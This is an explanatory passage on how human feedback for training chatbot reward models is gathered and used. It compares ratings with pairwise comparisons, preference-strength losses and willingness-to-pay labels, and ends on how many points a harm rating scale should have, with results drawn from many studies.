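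But for each quality, each expert judged every painting in about 24 comparisons and rated it only once. Rating 50 paintings on a five-point scale also produces many ties. Zhao and colleagues report that comparisons kept their advantage when they equalised the number of judgements, so the extra judgements don't fully explain it. Still, a reply in a chatbot's training set usually appears in only one comparison.

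An older experiment is closer to that situation. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018), 16 university students rated 800 machine translations from German to English on a five-point scale, and 14 compared the same translations in 400 pairs. Agreement between students was similarly low in both formats, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.23 for ratings and 0.24 for comparisons. Standardising each student's ratings raised the alpha for ratings to 0.28. Students repeated their own answers somewhat more consistently when comparing (0.51, against 0.40 for ratings), but with so few people this could be chance.

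Kreutzer and colleagues then trained a reward model on each kind of answer. They measured how well each model's scores correlated with the amount of editing new translations needed to match a human one. The correlation was -0.22 for the rating model and -0.13 for the comparison model (negative because better translations need less editing). They also used each reward model to improve a translation system. The system's BLEU score, a standard measure of overlap with human translations, rose from 27.0 to 28.1 with the rating model and to 27.8 with the comparison model. So the ratings were easier to learn from, although people did not agree on them much more than on the comparisons.

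One likely reason is that 800 translations gave 800 ratings but only 400 comparisons. The correlation test probably favoured ratings as well, because it ranked translations of many different sentences together, while the students had only compared translations of the same sentence. The results are also old, and the models were tiny by current standards. A large language model has already learned a good deal about text quality, so it may need fewer labels in either format.

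Greater consistency did not always help the models either. When the researchers kept only the eight raters who repeated their own answers most reliably, alpha rose to 0.51, but the correlation improved only from 0.22 to 0.23 and the translation system's score stayed at 28.1. Among the people who compared pairs, keeping only the five most reliable raised alpha to 0.39 but made the comparison model slightly worse.

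Agreement between labellers also depends on the comparison format. In *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons* (Gooding, Werner and Cărbune, 2023), six trained labellers at Google picked the best of five summaries with an average kappa of 0.59. When they used a new screen to rank as many of the best summaries as they liked, kappa was 0.46. The labellers had used the pick-one screen for six months, and agreement on the new one rose to 0.52 by the last 100 items. Unfamiliarity therefore explains some of the drop, but ranking several summaries was also harder than picking one.

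### When the two formats disagree

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) tested whether the reply with the higher rating usually wins a direct comparison, as it would if ratings and comparisons measured the same thing. The study used 500 pairs of replies from Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot. Thirteen online workers rated single replies from 1 to 7, and another 13 compared pairs, with the option to answer "equal". The researchers combined three people's answers for each item and converted each pair's ratings into a winner or a tie.

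The two formats disagreed on 58% of the pairs. The article's text gives 58% for people and 59.4% for the AI labeller GPT-3.5-Turbo, but its tables swap the two figures. Most of the disagreements in the table for human labellers involve a tie.

| Result for the 500 human pairs | Share |
|---|---|
| Same winner, or a tie in both formats | 40.6% |
| A tie in one format and a winner in the other | 45.0% |
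| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

Ratings and comparisons produced opposite winners for only one pair in seven. That is still a lot, because both formats produced a winner for just 41.5% of the pairs, and they disagreed on about a third of those. Ratings produced more ties than comparisons did (40.8% against 30.9%), partly because workers gave most replies a 5, 6 or 7, which leaves little room to separate two good replies.

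People disagree even when the format stays the same, though Bansal and colleagues treat the disagreement between ratings and comparisons as an effect of the format. In the comparison task, a fourth worker agreed with the combined answer of the other three 62.7% of the time, counting half a point when only one side said "equal". Scored the same way, ratings and comparisons agreed 63.1% of the time (40.6% full agreement plus half of the 45.0% where only one side said "equal"). Two unrelated sets of answers with the same totals would score about 56%. So changing the format produced about as much disagreement as changing the person, and neither kind of agreement was much better than chance.

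The format may still have had some effect, since the 63.1% comes from comparing two combined answers, which should be steadier than one worker's answer. Some workers' written reasons also suggest an effect. One prompt asked for a fill-in-the-blank question that obeyed a long list of rules. Two of the three workers who compared the replies preferred the second, one of them because the first was boring by comparison. The raters, who saw one reply at a time, gave the first a 4 and the second a 2 because the second broke more rules. People seem more likely to check a reply against the instructions when they see it alone, and to look for differences when they see two.

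Seeing replies side by side may therefore matter as much as the choice between a score and a preference. When the researchers had both replies rated together, the ratings ranked them differently from separately collected ratings on 58% of 500 pairs, although both formats used the same seven-point scale.

### Does each test favour its own format?

Bansal and colleagues also trained a reward model on each kind of label. This time the labels came from GPT-3.5-Turbo, because human labels were too expensive to collect in bulk. For every test prompt, Alpaca generated 64 replies and each reward model picked one. Human workers then judged the chosen replies against those of an older OpenAI model.

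When the workers compared responses, Alpaca won 33.9% of the time without a reward model, 39.2% with the rating model and 45.1% with the comparison model. When they gave ratings instead, the rating model came out slightly ahead, with a gain of 5.0 points against 4.3 for the comparison model. With 553 test prompts, that 0.7-point difference could easily be chance. The human results therefore show that the comparison model's advantage depends on how people judge the responses, but not that a rating test favours the rating model.

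The pattern was clearer when GPT-3.5-Turbo judged the responses and the researchers used a different reward model. In a rating test, the rating model won 47.7% of the time and the comparison model 42.0%. In a comparison test, the rating model won 43.9% of the time and the comparison model 47.3%. Turning the ratings into pairs before training did not remove the effect, so the different loss functions can't be the whole cause. But GPT-3.5-Turbo had also supplied the training labels, and each reward model may have learned GPT-3.5-Turbo's tendencies in one format. A team can guard against this by testing its model in both formats, preferably with judges who did not label the training data.

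### Both questions on one task

HelpSteer2-Preference, from 2024, used a different arrangement. For each prompt, three to five paid labellers saw two replies and rated each from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other qualities. Then, as part of the same task, they chose one of seven options:

- Response 1 is much better, better or slightly better.
- Response 2 is slightly better, better or much better.
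- Neither response is valid.

The "neither" option partly solves the problem of two bad replies, such as the guidelines' example of two that both give the wrong time in Singapore. But Wang and colleagues left "neither" answers out of the dataset, so the reward model never learned from them. They offered no tie option because they wanted labellers to look harder for small differences, and the guidelines told anyone who found none to prefer the shorter reply. This makes choices less random, but the reward model learns to favour short replies.

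### From a kappa of 0.489 to 0.878

Labellers often disagreed about which response was better and by how much. Wang and colleagues numbered the preferences from −3 (Response 1 is much better) to 3 (Response 2 is much better), with no zero. They measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones, and got 0.489 for the raw answers.

They then kept only the three most similar answers for each pair, and removed the 10% of pairs where even those three were more than two points apart. For example, if the answers were −3, −1, 2 and 3, the closest three (−1, 2 and 3) would span four points, so they would remove the pair. This filtering raised kappa to 0.843. Removing another 22% of pairs, whose average preference rounded to zero, raised it to 0.878 and left 7,118 pairs.

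Keeping only the most similar answers raises kappa almost automatically, even if some people guessed, and it did not make the labellers more reliable. It did make the training data more useful. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher, the researchers' best model before a final adjustment scored 93.7 with the filtering. Keeping the pairs with widely spread answers lowered the score to 92.7, and also using every answer instead of the closest three lowered it to 92.3. However, the filtered data contains fewer of the pairs on which people really differ.

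### Two ways to use the strength of a preference

The plain Bradley-Terry loss treats "slightly better" and "much better" the same. Wang and colleagues compared it with two losses that use the strength of the preference, m, which is 1, 2 or 3. Here Δ is the reward model's score for the chosen reply minus its score for the rejected one.

Margin loss: −log σ(Δ − m)

Scaled loss: −m log σ(Δ)

The margin loss, which Meta had used for Llama 2, trains the model to score the two replies further apart when the preference is stronger. The scaled loss, which was new, has the same effect as showing the model a pair labelled "much better" three times.

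| Model's score gap (Δ) | Labeller's answer | Plain loss | Margin loss | Scaled loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (right order) | Much better | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| 1 (right order) | Much better | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 |
| −1 (wrong order) | Slightly better | 1.31 | 2.13 | 1.31 |
| −3 (wrong order) | Much better | 3.05 | 6.00 | 9.15 |

In the two middle rows, the margin loss is the same whether the model ranks the pair correctly or incorrectly. The scaled loss is higher when the ranking is wrong, and by far the highest when the model scores a clearly worse response much higher than the better one.

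The scaled loss also gives less weight to slight preferences, which are probably less reliable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days. They chose the same reply in 73.9% of cases where they had first said "much better", but in only 58.6% where they had said "slightly better". The sample was small, but the researchers thought the slight preferences too inconsistent to use in their tests.

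### What the matched training runs found

Wang and colleagues trained reward models on the same prompts and replies, using either the ratings or the comparisons. Every reward model started from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta.

| Training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Ratings of all five qualities | 92.4 |
| Ratings of helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, plain loss | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, margin loss | 91.5 |
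| Comparisons, scaled loss | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings first, then comparisons with scaled loss | 93.7 |
| The same model after a final adjustment | 94.1 |

The researchers conclude that the format hardly matters as long as the loss uses all the information in the answers. The best rating model and the best comparison model score only 0.3 points apart, which fits this conclusion. Even that gap may not reflect a real difference, because for each run they tested several saved versions of the model on RewardBench and reported the best. The final adjustment raised the top score from 93.7 to 94.1 without any new labels, by moving the model's parameters further in the direction that training on comparisons had already moved them.

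Comparisons added information that the ratings lacked. When the researchers converted the ratings into pairs and trained the helpfulness model further on them, it scored 92.9, no better than before. Further training on real comparisons raised its score to 93.7. The researchers also trained a Llama chatbot on each set of pairs, using direct preference optimization. On AlpacaEval, where an AI grader compares a chatbot's replies with another model's, training on real comparisons raised Llama's score from 38.1 to 40.4, while training on converted ratings lowered it to 32.6.

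However, these tests may favour comparisons. RewardBench and AlpacaEval are both based on picking the better of two replies, and Bansal and colleagues found that a comparison test can overstate the quality of a model trained on comparisons. Neither checks whether a score of 3 means the same thing for two different prompts, and being able to compare scores across prompts is the main reason to collect ratings.

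### Why the two studies look opposed

Ratings and comparisons matched much more closely in HelpSteer2-Preference than in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues. In HelpSteer2-Preference, the difference between two replies' helpfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with how strongly labellers preferred one to the other.

The main reason is probably that the same labellers answered both questions on the same task. Someone who has just given one reply a 4 and the other a 2 is unlikely to prefer the one they gave a 2. In the 2023 experiment, different people gave the ratings and the comparisons, and the raters saw one reply at a time, so the workers could not be consistent in this way.

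Wang and colleagues also averaged several answers after discarding the outliers, which removes much of the noise that makes individual answers disagree. Bansal and colleagues combined three answers too, but did not select the most similar ones. The studies also measured agreement differently. If one reply is half a point ahead in the ratings and the comparison is a tie, that counts as a near match in a correlation but as a disagreement in a table of winners and ties.

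A team that asks separate groups of people should therefore not expect a correlation of 0.90, and the 58% disagreement rate reflects more than the difference in format. In both datasets, comparisons produced a winner for many pairs of replies with equal ratings, 45.5% of them in HelpSteer2-Preference and 67% in the human table from 2023. Comparisons can separate replies that get the same rating, though some of those preferences are probably noise.

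### AI graders and confident style

When language models do the labelling, changes in style sway comparisons much more than ratings. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested four open models as graders on pairs of chatbot replies. They took the reply that a grader had liked less and had another model rewrite it to sound more confident, more complicated or more flattering without changing its content. The graders switched to the rewritten reply in about 35% of cases when they compared the two replies, and in 9% when they scored each reply separately.

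Low sensitivity to style isn't enough to recommend ratings, because a scale that misses small differences would also look stable. The researchers also used prompts with strict formatting rules, so that a program could check the quality of the replies. When both replies followed the rules and differed only in style, separate scores were tied 85% to 93% of the time. The same graders declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of comparisons, even though the instructions allowed ties. When one reply broke the rules but sounded more confident, graders comparing the two often preferred it, especially if it broke only one or two rules. Separate scores stayed about as accurate as before.

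The graders were modest open models, and stronger ones may be harder to distract. Despite this weakness, comparisons can also match human opinion better. *TrustRoboReward* (2026) tested models that judge robots, and the best small model's comparisons correlated with human judgements at 0.55, while its separate scores correlated at 0.42. Both findings can hold if people are swayed by some of the same features as the models. A grader that favours a confident tone, as people do, will agree with them more often, but it will also reward a chatbot for sounding sure about an unsafe dose.

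Tripathi and colleagues also found that in 8% to 11% of the cases they tested, a model preferred A to B and B to C, but not A to C. No set of Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce these preferences, whatever loss function is used to fit them.

### Putting comparisons on a scale

A team doesn't have to collect every judgement in both formats to get the benefits of both. Zhao and colleagues used comparisons to put the paintings in order and a smaller set of ratings to fix the scale. They chose "anchor" paintings on whose ratings the experts largely agreed, at several levels of quality. They then converted each painting's position in the ranking, q, into a score from 1 to 5:

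score = 1 + 4 × σ(a × q + b)

The values of a and b come from the anchors. If a is 1 and b is 0, for instance, a painting at q = 0 scores 3.0 and one at q = 2 scores 4.5. The researchers calculated the rankings by two methods, and the resulting scores differed by an average of 0.16 points with anchors and 0.28 without them.

A chatbot developer could do the same with a few hundred replies that labellers agree are dangerous, acceptable or excellent, and use comparisons for the rest. But any mistake in the anchor ratings would carry over to the scale.

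## Does it help to ask how much better one response is?

An ordinary comparison counts every improvement as one win, whether the better reply corrects a dangerous dose or a spelling mistake. Whitfill and Slocum's medical error example shows that counting wins can favour the worse model. A developer who also knew the size of each improvement could avoid this.

### What the theorem says

If training could produce the best possible reply to every prompt, comparisons would be enough, because there would be nothing to trade off. In practice a developer has to choose from a limited set of models, F, that training can reach. Let D be a dataset of comparisons and f a training algorithm, and let π ≿ π′ mean that the developer likes model π at least as much as model π′. In these terms, the theorem of Whitfill and Slocum is that no f satisfies

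f(D, F) ≿ π for every π in F

for every possible F and every possible preference ≿. In other words, for any algorithm there is some developer who ends up with a worse model than they could have had.

The proof uses only two models and two prompts. Suppose Model 1 gives the better reply about painkillers and Model 2 writes the better poem. Two developers agree on both points, but one cares more about medicine and the other about poetry. Their comparisons are identical, so the algorithm gives both developers the same model, which is the wrong one for one of the two.

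The theorem assumes that the developer can rank any two models, that the rankings never go in a circle, that tiny changes to a model don't cause sudden jumps in preference, and that blending two models with the same third model doesn't reverse their order. Under these assumptions, a model's value is the sum, over all prompts, of the average score of its replies. Adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt doesn't change how the models rank. The developer therefore only has to decide whether improving a reply about painkillers matters more than improving a poem, not whether the reply is better than the poem.

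This worst-case result doesn't show how often comparisons fail or how badly. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) quantify the worst case in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*. They treat a chatbot as a set of skills, and training as learning which skill to use for which prompt. Even with unlimited, error-free comparisons, every training algorithm has some goal on which the best reachable model outperforms the one it produces by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of skills.

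In one of their examples, strategy A scores 1, 1 and 0 on three prompts, B scores 0, 0 and 1, and C scores 0.9 on all three. C has the highest total, 2.7, but never comes first. Standard RLHF is equivalent to a voting rule that awards points for rank, and that rule picks A. The researchers argue that comparisons can similarly discourage habits such as double-checking, which make most replies slightly worse but a few much better.

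### Why choice frequencies don't show importance

Bradley-Terry scores don't solve the problem, because they depend only on how often people choose each reply. If a share p of labellers prefers the first reply, the gap between the scores is ln(p / (1 − p)). Suppose 98 of 100 labellers prefer the reply with the spelling corrected in one comparison, and 99 of 100 prefer the reply with the dose corrected in another. The gaps are 3.9 and 4.6, so the dose correction counts for only 18% more. The gap measures how close labellers are to unanimous, which depends largely on how easy the difference is to see.

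Most datasets don't contain these frequencies. When one person judges a pair once, the observed share is 100% and the formula gives an infinite gap. A reward model can learn from similar pairs, but those pairs only show how reliably one kind of reply beats another.

### Asking for a price

Whitfill and Slocum asked labellers to put the better reply on top and enter the most they would pay to get it instead of the worse one, which economists call willingness to pay. Unlike ratings, prices have meaningful sizes, since $5 is worth five times as much as $1. The researchers also tried a version without money, where labellers valued each improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1. The dataset includes both kinds of answer.

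Five people, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, labelled more than 25,000 pairs of replies for about $15 an hour. Only one person labelled each pair used for training. The labellers reported that naming a price took roughly 6–10% longer than a plain comparison.

The researchers then adapted direct preference optimization (DPO) to use the prices. Let Δ be how far training has shifted the chatbot towards the better reply and away from the worse one, and let w be the price. The new loss is

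(Δ − w)²

Suppose a labeller would pay 5 to add the daily limit on paracetamol to a response and 0.1 to correct a spelling. At the start of training, Δ is 0 for both pairs. Ordinary DPO has a loss of 0.69 on each and pushes Δ up equally hard for both. The new loss is 25 for the limit and 0.01 for the spelling, and it pushes Δ up 50 times as hard for the limit. It stops pushing once Δ reaches the price, whereas ordinary DPO keeps increasing Δ.

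On pairs held out of training, the new method's squared error in predicting prices was about 56% lower than ordinary DPO's. This is weak evidence that the prices are more than noise, because the method was trained to predict prices and DPO was not. Whitfill and Slocum reason that the two errors would have been similar if the prices were only noise. But even with random prices, a model trained on squared error would learn to predict the average price for every pair and would beat a model whose predictions varied for unrelated reasons.

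They also found that the prices cluster more tightly than a logistic distribution, and take this as evidence against the Bradley-Terry model. I don't think this follows, because the model assumes that people's errors in judging a given pair follow a logistic distribution, while the true differences between pairs can follow any distribution.

### What the prices did for trained models

The first of three training experiments tested how well each method matched labellers' overall preferences. Labellers put a price on the difference between two models' responses to each of three prompts, then said which model they preferred. The price-based method favoured a model they liked at least as much as the other in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for DPO. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, the price-based method was right 92% of the time and DPO 33%, with both counted as right if the labeller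 was indifferent. However, labellers may have chosen a model by adding up their own prices.

In the second experiment, a reward model supplied exact, simulated prices. The price-based method earned a 50% higher average reward, and did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO after 14,000. These results show how much perfect answers would help, but people's answers are much noisier.

The third experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter chatbot on the real prices.

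| Test | DPO | Price-based method |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the reply the labeller preferred | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by the labeller's price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Same, only pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, only pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a chatbot benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

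The price-based method got about as many pairs right as DPO but did better on the important ones, as the theory predicts. The row weighted by Claude's judgement is more convincing than the one weighted by price, since it doesn't use the labellers' prices to measure importance. But most of these figures are close to chance, and the researchers give no margins of error. The results also depend heavily on the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With a weaker penalty, the figures in the first row become 50% and 65%, and with a stronger one, both methods score 34%.

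### Do the prices mean what they should?

The labellers didn't pay for any replies. Whitfill and Slocum respond that economists frequently find that real and hypothetical payments are fairly similar. Rescaling the prices also removes the error if labellers overstate every price by the same factor. It would not help if they exaggerated more about some topics than others, for example by claiming to value safety more than they would if they had to pay.

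Money also means different things to different people. The researchers divide each labeller's prices by that labeller's standard deviation, which puts everyone on a similar scale. But this gives someone who rightly finds most differences trivial as much influence as someone who sees many serious problems. Because no two people priced the same training pair, we can't tell from the training data whether a labeller is stingy or just had pairs with smaller differences. On a small separate set, labellers agreed with one another about 67% of the time.

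More basically, the theorem is about the developer's priorities, but labellers set the price according to their own. A labeller with a healthy back might offer very little for better advice about painkillers, and one who doesn't know the daily limit would offer nothing for a reply that includes it. A developer could instead ask how much the improvement would be worth to the person who asked the question, though that makes the payment even more hypothetical.

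### Importance, confidence and agreement

Most developers ask labellers to describe how much better a response is in words, such as "slightly better" or "much better". Labellers can take these words to describe how much the improvement matters, how sure they are of their choice, or how many people would agree with them. If the only difference between two responses is a corrected spelling mistake, the corrected one is "slightly better" in the first sense but "much better" in the other two.

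Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* that labellers be told "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the reply. This gives developers a number to train on, but it measures agreement rather than importance, so it doesn't solve the problem of the spelling mistake. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) avoids numbers by asking which of two preferences is stronger. GPT-4.1 supplied those answers, and it was instructed to treat a preference as stronger when the chosen reply is "clearly better", which also leaves out importance.

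On real human data, agreement between labellers has been more useful than the strength of preference they state. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) used a dataset in which four people judged each pair and said whether their preference was slight or clear. The researchers trained reward models to give stronger preferences larger score gaps. Using stated strength improved the RewardBench 2 score by 0.6 points over the plain Bradley-Terry loss, which could easily be chance. Using agreement among the four labellers improved it by 3.0 points. With agreement, the model also matched the plain loss using about 30% fewer pairs, but each pair needed four labels. A team that collects one label per pair would spend far more on the extra labels than it saved.

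Labellers' ratings of strength helped more in *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). The margin and scaled losses used for HelpSteer2-Preference require the developer to choose a number for each level of strength. Afsharrad and colleagues instead let the model learn where one level ends and the next begins. For example, if "slightly better" covers score gaps from 0.5 to 1.5 and the model's gap is 1, the probability of "slightly better" is σ(1.5 − 1) − σ(0.5 − 1), or about 24%. Training raises the probability of the answer the labeller gave.

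With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this method made 282 errors on RewardBench, compared with 433 for the plain loss. Its advantage over other methods that use strength was smaller, and it had the best average in three of six combinations of model and dataset. When the researchers moved every training label by one level, the scores barely changed. Labellers may therefore not need to agree exactly on what "slightly" means, as long as their errors are this small.

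### The same question three days later

Strength labels can also show which choices are likely to last, as in the three-day retest from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. Ten people again compared pairs of replies to their own past ChatGPT queries, without seeing their earlier answers. One reply in each pair used personal information about them.

| First answer | Chose the same reply again | Share |
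|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

The difference between strong and slight preferences is in the expected direction, but with so few pairs it could be chance. The slight preferences were probably better than guesses. Labellers answered "about the same" for 18% of the judgements in the main dataset, and someone choosing at random with that share of ties would repeat a preference only about 41% of the time.

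The researchers note that their best model predicted strong preferences with 72.8% accuracy, close to the 73.9% at which people repeated them. This may make the model look closer to perfect than it is. Suppose each person has a settled preference, and each answer matches it with probability q, independently of the other answer. Two answers then agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

If we ignore ties, agreement of 73.9% implies that q is about 85%. A model that perfectly predicted everyone's settled preference would therefore match about 85% of the labels. For slight preferences, q is about 71%.

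### What a team loses by dropping weak preferences

The researchers kept only the 291 strong preferences out of the 821 judgements that passed their quality checks. This made the training data more consistent, but discarding the rest removed 382 slight preferences and 148 ties. By the usual measure in information theory, a label that is right 71% of the time carries about a third as much information as one that is right 85% of the time. If the rough estimates above are correct, the slight preferences held about 30% of the information in all the non-tied answers.

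Large developers have made similar choices. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) quotes a 2022 paper in which Anthropic dropped ties and the weakest preferences, then gave all the others equal weight. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's labellers rated how much better the preferred response was on a four-level scale, and Meta trained only on the top two levels, "significantly better" and "better". This filtering removes many trivial improvements from the training data, but correcting a dose still counts no more than any other clear improvement.

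Dropping weak preferences also discards more of the data as a chatbot improves. *Llama 2* (2023) describes 14 weekly batches containing more than a million comparisons. As newer versions of the chatbot wrote the replies, the share of near-ties rose sharply and the share of strong preferences fell. A reward model trained only on obvious differences is also not trained on close calls, which are increasingly what it has to judge.

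A team can instead keep weak preferences and give them less weight, as the scaled loss does, or train towards a probability such as 0.75 instead of 1. Liu, Pan and colleagues tested the second approach with simulated labels from a strong reward model. A small Llama model scored 76.7% on RewardBench when the only labels were "better" and "worse", 80.2% when ties were allowed, and 81.0% with five levels. When they kept the number of pairs fixed and made a quarter of them ties, the Llama model's score hardly changed, while a small Gemma model's rose from 83.2% to 84.9%. Simulated labels are right on average by design, so human labels may bring smaller gains.

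## How many points should a harm scale have?

Comparisons can't show how harmful a reply is, however strong the preference, so a developer who needs to know this has to ask for a rating. Someone must then choose the number of points on the scale, and there is no standard number. In *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (2025), Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues found that well-known papers on training from human feedback used scales of 3 to 19 points.

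Asked a yes/no question about harm, labellers would give the same "yes" to a reply that omits a dose limit and a reply that explains how to poison a water supply. A longer scale can separate the two, and it gives labellers somewhere to put borderline cases. It can also show how strongly people disagree. Kagrecha and colleagues imagine two public policies, one on abortion and one on traffic, each with 60% approval. A scale with more points might show strong feelings on both sides about abortion and mild ones about traffic.

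A yes/no answer carries at most one bit of information, and a five-point rating at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. But the extra information is useful only if it is about the reply, and some of it will reflect the labeller instead.

### What people do with the extra points

Some people favour the ends of a scale whatever the question, which survey researchers call extreme responding. A labeller who only chooses 1 or 5 is in effect answering a yes/no question, and may also have too much influence on the model. Suppose a reward model trained with squared error outputs 3 for a reply. A label of 5 produces twice the gradient of a label of 4, so a labeller who favours the ends of the scale affects training more than one who thinks the reply is equally harmful but chooses 4.

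Other people tend to choose the middle of the scale. Weijters, Cabooter and Schillewaert (2010) explain in *The Effect of Rating Scale Format on Response Styles* that a midpoint attracts both people who have no opinion and people who have strong opinions on both sides. On a harm scale, a labeller might give a 3 to a slightly risky reply, to excellent advice with one dangerous sentence, and to a reply about a drug they have never heard of, so the model would be trained on the same number for all three.

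Survey researchers have argued for decades about whether scales should have a midpoint. Supporters say that people with a neutral view should be able to express it, and opponents say that a midpoint lets people avoid thinking. Weijters and colleagues expect people with no opinion to split about evenly if there is no midpoint. People with mixed feelings tend to give a negative answer instead, possibly because they resent having to choose. If a task asks labellers whether they agree that a reply is toxic, the negative answer is "disagree", so removing the midpoint could make doubtful replies look safer.

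Even labellers who use the whole scale may mean different things by a 3, because some are stricter than others or because the labels are unclear. Weijters and colleagues describe a four-point scale with labels only at the ends, "fully disagree" and "fully agree". People might read the second point as "slightly disagree", "disagree" or even "agree".

### What survey research says about length

In *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, Preston and Colman (2000) had 149 people, mostly students, rate a shop or restaurant they had visited. Each person rated the same five aspects of the service on 11 different scales, and 129 of them repeated the ratings one to three weeks later. The researchers also asked for an overall score from 0 to 100 and checked how well the ratings on each scale correlated with it.

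| Points on the scale | Correlation with the same person's later ratings | Correlation with the overall score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| 7 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| 9 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| 11 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| 101 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

Scales with two to four points did worst, and adding points beyond about seven brought little improvement. But the differences are small. None of the differences in the last column was statistically significant, and the five-point scale's repeatability did not differ significantly from any other scale's. People liked the ten-point scale best, followed closely by the seven- and nine-point scales.

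Lozano, García-Cueto and Muñiz (2008) give similar advice in *Effect of the Number of Response Categories on the Reliability and Validity*. Based on a simulation, they recommend four to seven points and warn against offering more points than people can tell apart. Other researchers disagree about the best number. A paper in *Contributed Paper Session (CPS)*, a volume from a 2019 statistics congress, cites a 2014 study in which Revilla, Saris and Krosnick got better data from five points than from seven or eleven. Preston and Colman themselves cite a 1971 experiment by Matell and Jacoby, who concluded that two points may be enough.

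These results may not carry over to harm labels, because survey researchers usually combine answers to several questions. Preston and Colman added up five ratings before comparing them with the overall score, so even their two-point scale produced six possible totals. Lozano and colleagues simulated 30 questions per person. A labeller normally gives only one harm rating per reply, so a short scale may lose more detail than these studies suggest.

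Labels and layout also affect answers. In an online experiment with 1,207 people, Weijters and colleagues compared scales of four, five, six and seven points, with labels either on every point or only at the ends. They expected full labelling to make people agree more often. They also expected it to reduce extreme answers, because labelled points attract people. The format strongly affected how people spread their answers across the scale. It also affected how often they contradicted themselves, for example by agreeing both that they were happy and that they were sad.

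If labellers are asked to agree or disagree that a reply is toxic, a general tendency to agree would raise the toxicity ratings. A scale from "not harmful" to "extremely harmful" avoids that wording. It also avoids an ambiguity, because "strongly agree that this is toxic" could mean that the reply is very toxic or that the labeller is very sure.

Weijters, Millet and Cabooter found in four experiments that people choose more extreme answers when the options run down the screen instead of across it (*Extremity in horizontal and vertical Likert scale format responses*). A team that switches the layout of its labelling screen halfway through a project could mistake this effect for a change in the chatbot.

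### Keeping five levels in training

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the detail in a five-point scale improves a trained model. The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to judge replies from a model without safety training to prompts about gender. Each person rated five replies on five qualities, which produced 27,375 ratings. For toxicity, the options ran from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

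The researchers made three versions of the toxicity data and trained seven open models on each, using DPO. The models had 1 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini then scored the toxicity of their replies from 0 to 1.

| Training data | How the researchers made it | Average fall in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Five-point | Original answers | 0.242 |
| Three-point | Merged "strongly disagree" with "disagree", and "strongly agree" with "agree" | 0.225 |
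| Binary | Merged the same answers and dropped the neutral ones | 0.198 |

The five-point data reduced toxicity 22% more than the binary data, a statistically significant difference. But everyone had answered the same five-point question, so the experiment tests whether to keep the detail in training and doesn't show what would have happened if labellers had answered a yes/no question. Some who chose "neutral" would then have said "yes" and others "no", but the binary data leaves out their answers. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that merging answers may change their meaning, and recommend collecting ratings on scales of different lengths.

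The five-point data may have helped by supplying more training examples, without the models learning anything about which replies were worst. DPO trains on pairs made of a better-rated and a worse-rated reply, and ignores how far apart the ratings are. Five levels allow ten combinations of two different ratings. After the merging, only eight of those combinations still have two different ratings, and only four do once the neutral answers are removed, so the binary data probably produced fewer usable pairs.

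In another experiment, the researchers trained models to reduce toxicity and improve emotional awareness together. They compared DPO with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that, unlike DPO, uses the size of a rating. For toxicity, they converted the five answers into rewards of 1.0, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the steps next to "neutral" were larger than the steps at the ends. Toxicity fell by 0.020 with GRPO and by 0.159 with DPO. This isn't evidence against using severity, because the two methods differ in many other ways, but it does show that someone has to choose the reward for each answer.

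How the team combined people's ratings had a larger effect than the number of points on the scale. About three people rated each reply, and they gave different ratings in 85% of cases. Toxicity fell by 0.242 when the researchers trained on every rating, 0.229 when they averaged each reply's ratings, 0.158 when they took a majority vote, and 0.039 when they kept only the replies everyone agreed on.

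Training on every rating may do better partly because it provides more data. But averages and majority votes both leave one label per reply, so the number of labels doesn't explain the gap between them. Suppose two people strongly disagree that a reply is toxic and a third strongly agrees. A majority vote discards the third answer and gives "strongly disagree". With answers numbered from 1 to 5, the average is 2.3, which rounds to "disagree" and still partly reflects the third answer.

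### Do higher scores mean worse replies?

A team can also check whether its labellers use the points as intended. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, a study from Google, define "responsiveness to severity" by two properties. Items with higher scores should be more likely to be violations, and violations should tend to get higher scores than other items. If S is the labeller's score and U is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, these become

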